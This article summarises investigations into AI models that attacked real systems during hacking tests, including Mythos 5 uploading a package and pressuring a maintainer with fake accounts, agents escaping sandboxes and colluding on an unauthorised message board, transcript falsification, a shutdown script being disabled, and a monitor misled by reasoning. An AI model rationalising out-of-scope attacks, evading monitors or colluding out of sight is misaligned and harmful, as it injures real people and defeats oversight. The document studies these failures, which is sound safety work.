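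But confidence in a starting assumption should fall as evidence against it builds up. Suppose the model begins 99% sure that everything is simulated, and each piece of evidence is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After seven independent pieces, the odds are 128 to 99 in favour of the real internet. Mythos 5 saw far more than seven, though many of them were related, and a good enough simulation could have produced them all. Mythos 5 also never ran a systematic test to find out whether it was in a simulation.

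Its written reasoning also misled another model. Anthropic later ran one of its monitors, a language model that looks for sabotage and unusually reckless behaviour, over the transcript. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions when it could read the reasoning, but about 50% when the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the messages, actions and results.

The effect was reversed for the internal research model. The monitor flagged nothing when it saw only the actions, but it caught the incident when it could read the reasoning, because the model had described the harm there. A monitor that always ignored written reasoning would therefore have missed this attack.

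### Questions in the middle of a run

The researchers also stopped the Mythos 5 transcript at many points, inserted a question from a human about whether the model's actions might affect real systems, and recorded its answers. The answers show what the model would have said at each point if somebody had interrupted it to ask.

Shortly after it decided to upload the package, Mythos 5 acknowledged a possible real-world impact in about 88% of its answers. By action 250, that share had fallen to about 15%, and when the model published the package, more than a thousand actions later, it was close to zero.

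The figure jumped back to about 40% after a compaction, when the harness replaced the model's long history with a summary to save space. A summary adds no new evidence about the outside world, so the jump suggests that the model's answers depended heavily on how its history was worded.

When the researchers presented the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read, the model acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers, up from 13%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model holds back concerns when it communicates with humans. That is possible, but inviting a model to write a private note may also encourage doubts that it would not otherwise have had.

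The model sometimes conceded a small chance of harm, such as 10%, and the researchers then asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the concession and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or reduced its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then called this "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to between 1% and 2%.

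Anthropic argues that when a model gives two contradictory answers, at least one can't be an honest report of its beliefs. But a model with no settled belief could also contradict itself without hiding anything. Mythos 5's answers are therefore good evidence that its statements about its situation were unreliable, but weaker evidence that it was dishonest.

### Editing the evidence

If the belief in a simulation caused the attack, weakening that belief should have made the attack less likely. Anthropic tested this prediction as follows:

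1. Choose a point before the harmful action. One of these was action 67, where Mythos 5 was about to commit to uploading the package.
2. Edit the latest tool output, or add a new one, so that it contains signs of either a real system or a simulated one.
3. Let the model continue for five turns, with another Claude model inventing the results of its tool calls.
4. Have a language model judge what Mythos 5 wrote and what it did.

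At action 67, the model mentioned that its target might be real in about 88% of runs when it saw signs of a real system, compared with about 11% otherwise. But it acted outside the test environment in about 45% of runs, whichever evidence it saw. In one run it wrote that it was looking at the real package index or a very complete simulation, and was "proceeding regardless".

This is the strongest evidence against the July explanation, because it tests the supposed cause directly. But it doesn't show that Mythos 5 would knowingly attack anyone. A model can mention that a target might be real and still think it very unlikely. When the researchers asked the model afterwards whether its actions might affect real people or systems, it acknowledged that they might in only 17% of its answers after signs of a real system, compared with 10% without them. The margins of error for these two figures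 overlap.

The researchers then added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. After that, the model never continued with the original upload, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead. So its view of the environment did affect its actions, but only when the evidence was conclusive. Mythos 5 seems to have treated any remaining chance of a simulation as permission to continue.

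The 45% also means the original decision wasn't inevitable, since the model took no such action within five turns in more than half of the reruns from the same point. You can't see this from a single transcript, and an explanation that makes the attack look certain would be wrong.

### A reminder that wore off

In another experiment, the researchers inserted a user message near a harmful action, telling Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope and that it must not touch any others. When this message came last, 90% of runs stopped immediately. That fell to 55%, 45% and 40% when one, two or three turns separated the message from the action. Without the message, no runs stopped.

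Anthropic calls this a momentum effect, where the model carries on partly because it has already been doing so. Anthropic found the same pattern in the other two models. Momentum could also help explain the biased reading of the evidence, since a model that keeps acting on an assumption fills its history with text written as if the assumption were true.

The decline may be less steep in practice than in these results. The turns after the earlier reminders seem to come from the original run, in which nobody had given a reminder. The edited history therefore shows a model that received a clear instruction and did not follow it for three turns, and a language model may continue that pattern. In a live run, a reminder at the same point would probably have stopped the model before those turns. The percentages are also all multiples of five, so each could come from as few as 20 runs, and the differences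 between 55%, 45% and 40% could be due to chance.

Even so, the result gives developers a reason not to assume that task limits stated only at the start of a long run will still restrain the model many hours later.

### What the activations added

All of this evidence comes from what the model wrote or did. To look for beliefs it hadn't written down, the researchers used two tools on its activations. One was the natural language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words.

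They looked at 234 actions where Mythos 5's reasoning explicitly called something simulated. For 44 of them (19%), the autoencoder's descriptions suggested that it was real, although nothing in the nearby text did. In one case, the model wrote about a simulated payment page while the description referred to a real one.

The payment page was real, so the description may be about the page and not the model's opinion of it, even though it looks like a hidden belief. Anthropic also doesn't give a corresponding rate for text about things that were simulated, so it's hard to say how unusual 19% is.

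The second tool was the template lens, which compares an activation with a template for each word. To make the template for "perhaps", researchers collect many passages containing "perhaps" and average the model's activations from just before it. The template lens only measures how much an activation resembles the ones that usually come before a word, whereas the Jacobian lens estimates what the model will go on to write.

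Suppose, as an invented example, that activations have only two numbers. The template for "perhaps" is (0.6, 0.8), the template for "certainly" is (0.8, −0.6), and the model's activation at some token is (3, 4). One simple way to measure resemblance is to multiply the matching numbers and add the results. This gives 1.8 + 3.2 = 5 for "perhaps" and 2.4 − 2.4 = 0 for "certainly". The activation looks like one that comes before "perhaps", even if the model goes on to write a confident sentence.

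In sentences where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, words such as "probably" and "perhaps" scored unusually high at 11.6% of tokens, compared with 8.2% in a matched set of other sentences. About 70% of the apparent hedging would therefore have been there anyway. A word's template also captures whatever else tends to come before that word. If people often write "perhaps" when they speculate about how something works, the lens may be detecting speculation about how the simulation worked rather than doubt about whether the environment was simulated.

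The researchers also applied the autoencoder to 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 said that its actions were harmless. In 103 of these (4%), the descriptions repeatedly suggested rationalisation, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that these descriptions could just be accurate summaries of the text, because the model was arguing that its environment was simulated and would probably have gone on with its task afterwards.

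For the internal research model, the researchers tried to check whether such signals were meaningful. They found them in 10 of 210 answers where the model said it would never attack a real target but then continued with its task. They found no reliable signal in answers where it accepted that the target was real and stopped. But those answers contained no argument for continuing, so the autoencoder had none to describe. A better comparison would use answers in which a model argues, correctly and for good reasons, that it may continue.

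Anthropic calls the internal evidence only weakly suggestive and inconclusive on its own. The autoencoder can invent things, the template lens only scores single words, and the results of both depend on details of how researchers set them up. Anthropic still trusts written reasoning and answers to questions the most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. This preference is surprising, since relying on the models' own statements misled Anthropic in July. The evidence that changed the diagnosis came mainly from comparing fresh copies with the original run and edited transcripts with unedited ones.

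### Two other models with different faults

The internal research model took the possibility of a real target more seriously than Mythos 5 did. It used about 50,000 tokens to test whether the internet it had reached was real, and wrongly concluded that it was in a sealed replica. In its reasoning, it counted 31% of the evidence as real, while fresh copies of the model counted 66%. When the researchers replayed this stage, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time.

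Unlike Mythos 5, it readily admitted the problem. When the researchers asked whether it had treated the evidence in a biased way, it conceded this at least in part in every answer, and in 28% of answers it changed its conclusion to say that the environment was real.

Its view of the environment also had a clear effect on its behaviour. Near the end of the original run, it recognised the name of a real company and stopped attacking it. The researchers replayed up to ten actions from that point with different edits:

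| Edit | Runs that backed off |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Company details changed to look fictional | 0% |
| Model's reasoning begins by stating that the target is real | 100% |
| Model's reasoning begins by stating that it is simulated | 0% |

The first row undermines another part of the July account. Anthropic had taken some comfort in its newest model stopping by itself, but this now looks like luck. If each stretch of ten actions gave an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have had a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. If the chances weren't independent, it might never have stopped.

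The model also had too few ways to end the task. The researchers changed its instructions to say that it could stop without penalty if the environment had failed. In every run from the point where its target had shut down, the model then gave up within four turns. In a fourth incident, which Anthropic discovered in August, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had made its own target unreachable. It tried to end the task, but a fault in the harness prevented this, and it tried seven more times during the run. In these two cases, a working way to end the task might have prevented the attack without any change to the model.

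Opus 4.7 had a different fault. When the researchers asked whether the company was real rather than simulated, it said yes 89% of the time, but it also said 75% of the time that it had permission to access the system. It assumed the company had arranged this with the organisers, because the site was reachable and had the right name. When the researchers asked who had given this permission, it always conceded that it had no permission.

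They tested both possible explanations by editing its transcript:

| Edit | Any contact with the real site | Attempts to change data, get past a login or scan the site |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| Record showing that the business is years old | 67% | 17% |
| Banner stating that access isn't permitted | 23% | 2% |
| Note from the user prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

Evidence about permission made a large difference to Opus 4.7's behavior, but more evidence that the company was real made almost none, as expected for a model that already accepted this. The edits therefore separate two explanations that fit the original transcript equally well. A list of permitted targets would probably have prevented the attack, while a warning that the internet was real would have done little.

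### Looking for a cause in training

None of these experiments explains how the models came to reason this way. Anthropic searched its training data and compared models going back to the Claude 4 series but didn't find a single cause.

One possible cause was reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. Milder forms of biased reasoning did occur during this stage. For example, Mythos 5 sometimes decided that breaking a rule was acceptable because the automatic tests wouldn't check for it. But such reasoning fell from 3.4% of episodes to 2.0% as training went on, which suggests that the training wasn't rewarding it overall.

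Anthropic also noted that many of its training environments are simulated. A model trained in them may learn to assume a simulation whenever it is unsure. This habit is an alternative explanation to motivated reasoning, because it would lead to the same mistake even when the model had nothing to gain. The fresh copies judged most of the evidence to be real, which counts against a simple version of this explanation. A more direct test would be to give the model a task it can complete only if its environment is real. Motivated reasoning should then lead the model to say "real", while the habit should still lead it to say "simulated".

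Biased reasoning can't be the whole reason why Mythos 5 stood out. Anthropic scored models' biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10 in 12 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, and its successors Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged less than 2, but most of the older models scored worse than Mythos 5, with averages of up to 5.9. Yet in simulated hacking tasks, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, while four older or less capable models did so in 21% to 39%. Mythos 5 may have acted harmfully more often because it was more persistent or skilled than other models with the same fault.

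The best evidence about training comes from Anthropic's decision, which it now regrets, to release one version of Mythos 5 over another. The unreleased version's training included some tasks that were impossible to complete properly, and rewarded the model only for accepting that they were. Anthropic released the version trained without these tasks because employees found it more useful. In a later experiment, the researchers returned to a checkpoint from midway through training and continued with a wider set of such tasks. The resulting model averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released one. This shows that more of this training helps, but not that leaving it out caused the attack, because the new set of tasks was broader than the one Anthropic had removed.

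Anthropic also suspects that models learn to cross boundaries when training accidentally rewards cheating. It deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments that allowed cheating, and the model carried out a simulated attack that Mythos 5 and the other released models never attempted. Cheating in training can therefore make a model more dangerous, but the result does little to explain what went wrong with Mythos 5, which behaved differently in this test.

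### A second incident with the same model

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had a similar problem with its own tests in July. It ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. UK AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

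The internet connection was deliberate this time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unauthorised actions in 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs. A false statement about internet access therefore can't be necessary to explain such actions.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the summary of earlier work that the model received just before it submitted the code. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools or asked it about the maintainer.

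After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. This agrees with what Anthropic found at action 67, that information changed what the model said much more easily than what it did, and that an explicit prohibition usually prevented the attack.

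Five of the six other models in this experiment showed a similar gap between their answers and their actions, but the size of the gap depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all of them Claude.

Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the models' arguments that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 often pointed out that the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, and concluded that the maintainer must be an AI agent, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Mythos 5 gave more of these bad arguments than less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. All of the bad arguments favoured continuing, which the researchers take as evidence of motivated reasoning.

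Both investigations ran their follow-up tests in simulations, because nobody can safely repeat these attacks on the real internet. This is a weakness, because a model that says its environment is simulated in such a test is right. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their edited-summary experiments because it recognised simulations too often.

A model may also behave well because it suspects that its behaviour is being tested. In 100 new simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. But newer Claude models also suspected much more often that the scenario was a test of alignment. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the drop comes from better alignment and how much from this suspicion.

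### When investigators have only the transcripts

Anthropic was investigating its own models and the UK institute a failure in its own tests, so each had reasons to prefer some explanations to others, although Anthropic's revised account is less favourable to its model than the first. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript from its own incident, with some details removed, so others can check part of the analysis. It has also signed an agreement that lets METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigate with access to transcripts and staff. The UK institute is sharing its transcripts with METR too.

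The terms of such access matter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed a different Anthropic document for METR. The reviewers worked only from the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions. The reviewers expect better terms in future.

An incident at OpenAI shows what outsiders can and can't do with limited access. In July, agents taking a hacking test escaped their closed environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to an internal prototype model. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

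The three investigators reconstructed much of what happened. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and that 700 of them joined the attack. But *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) points out that the investigators couldn't run the main model. They had about 1,300 transcripts, and in roughly 7% of those they evaluated, agents had successfully falsified small parts.

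Without access to the model, nobody could edit a transcript to see whether the agents behaved differently, or ask a fresh copy how it interpreted the evidence. With only the Mythos 5 transcript, an investigator would have seen a model repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation, and might easily have reached Anthropic's July conclusion. The Decoder reports that METR now wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. For deeper investigations, METR also recommends removing parts of the training data to see what changes.

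Some cases need less work. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a clearer prompt was enough to support the diagnosis that a Gemini agent had disabled a shutdown script out of confusion. Anthropic's reminder about scope was a similar fix, but it lost much of its effect within a few turns, which is a good reason to think that confusion wasn't the main fault in Mythos 5.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on present-day safety, including finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour and detecting misalignment that models don't put into words. The team had previously focused on a long-term attempt to understand networks completely. One reason Lindsey gives for the change is that newer models can do more without writing their reasoning down, and he reports that Mythos 5.2 is much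 better at this than earlier Claude models. Investigators of the next incident may therefore have less written reasoning to go on, and may have to rely more on activation readings of the kind that were inconclusive for Mythos 5.
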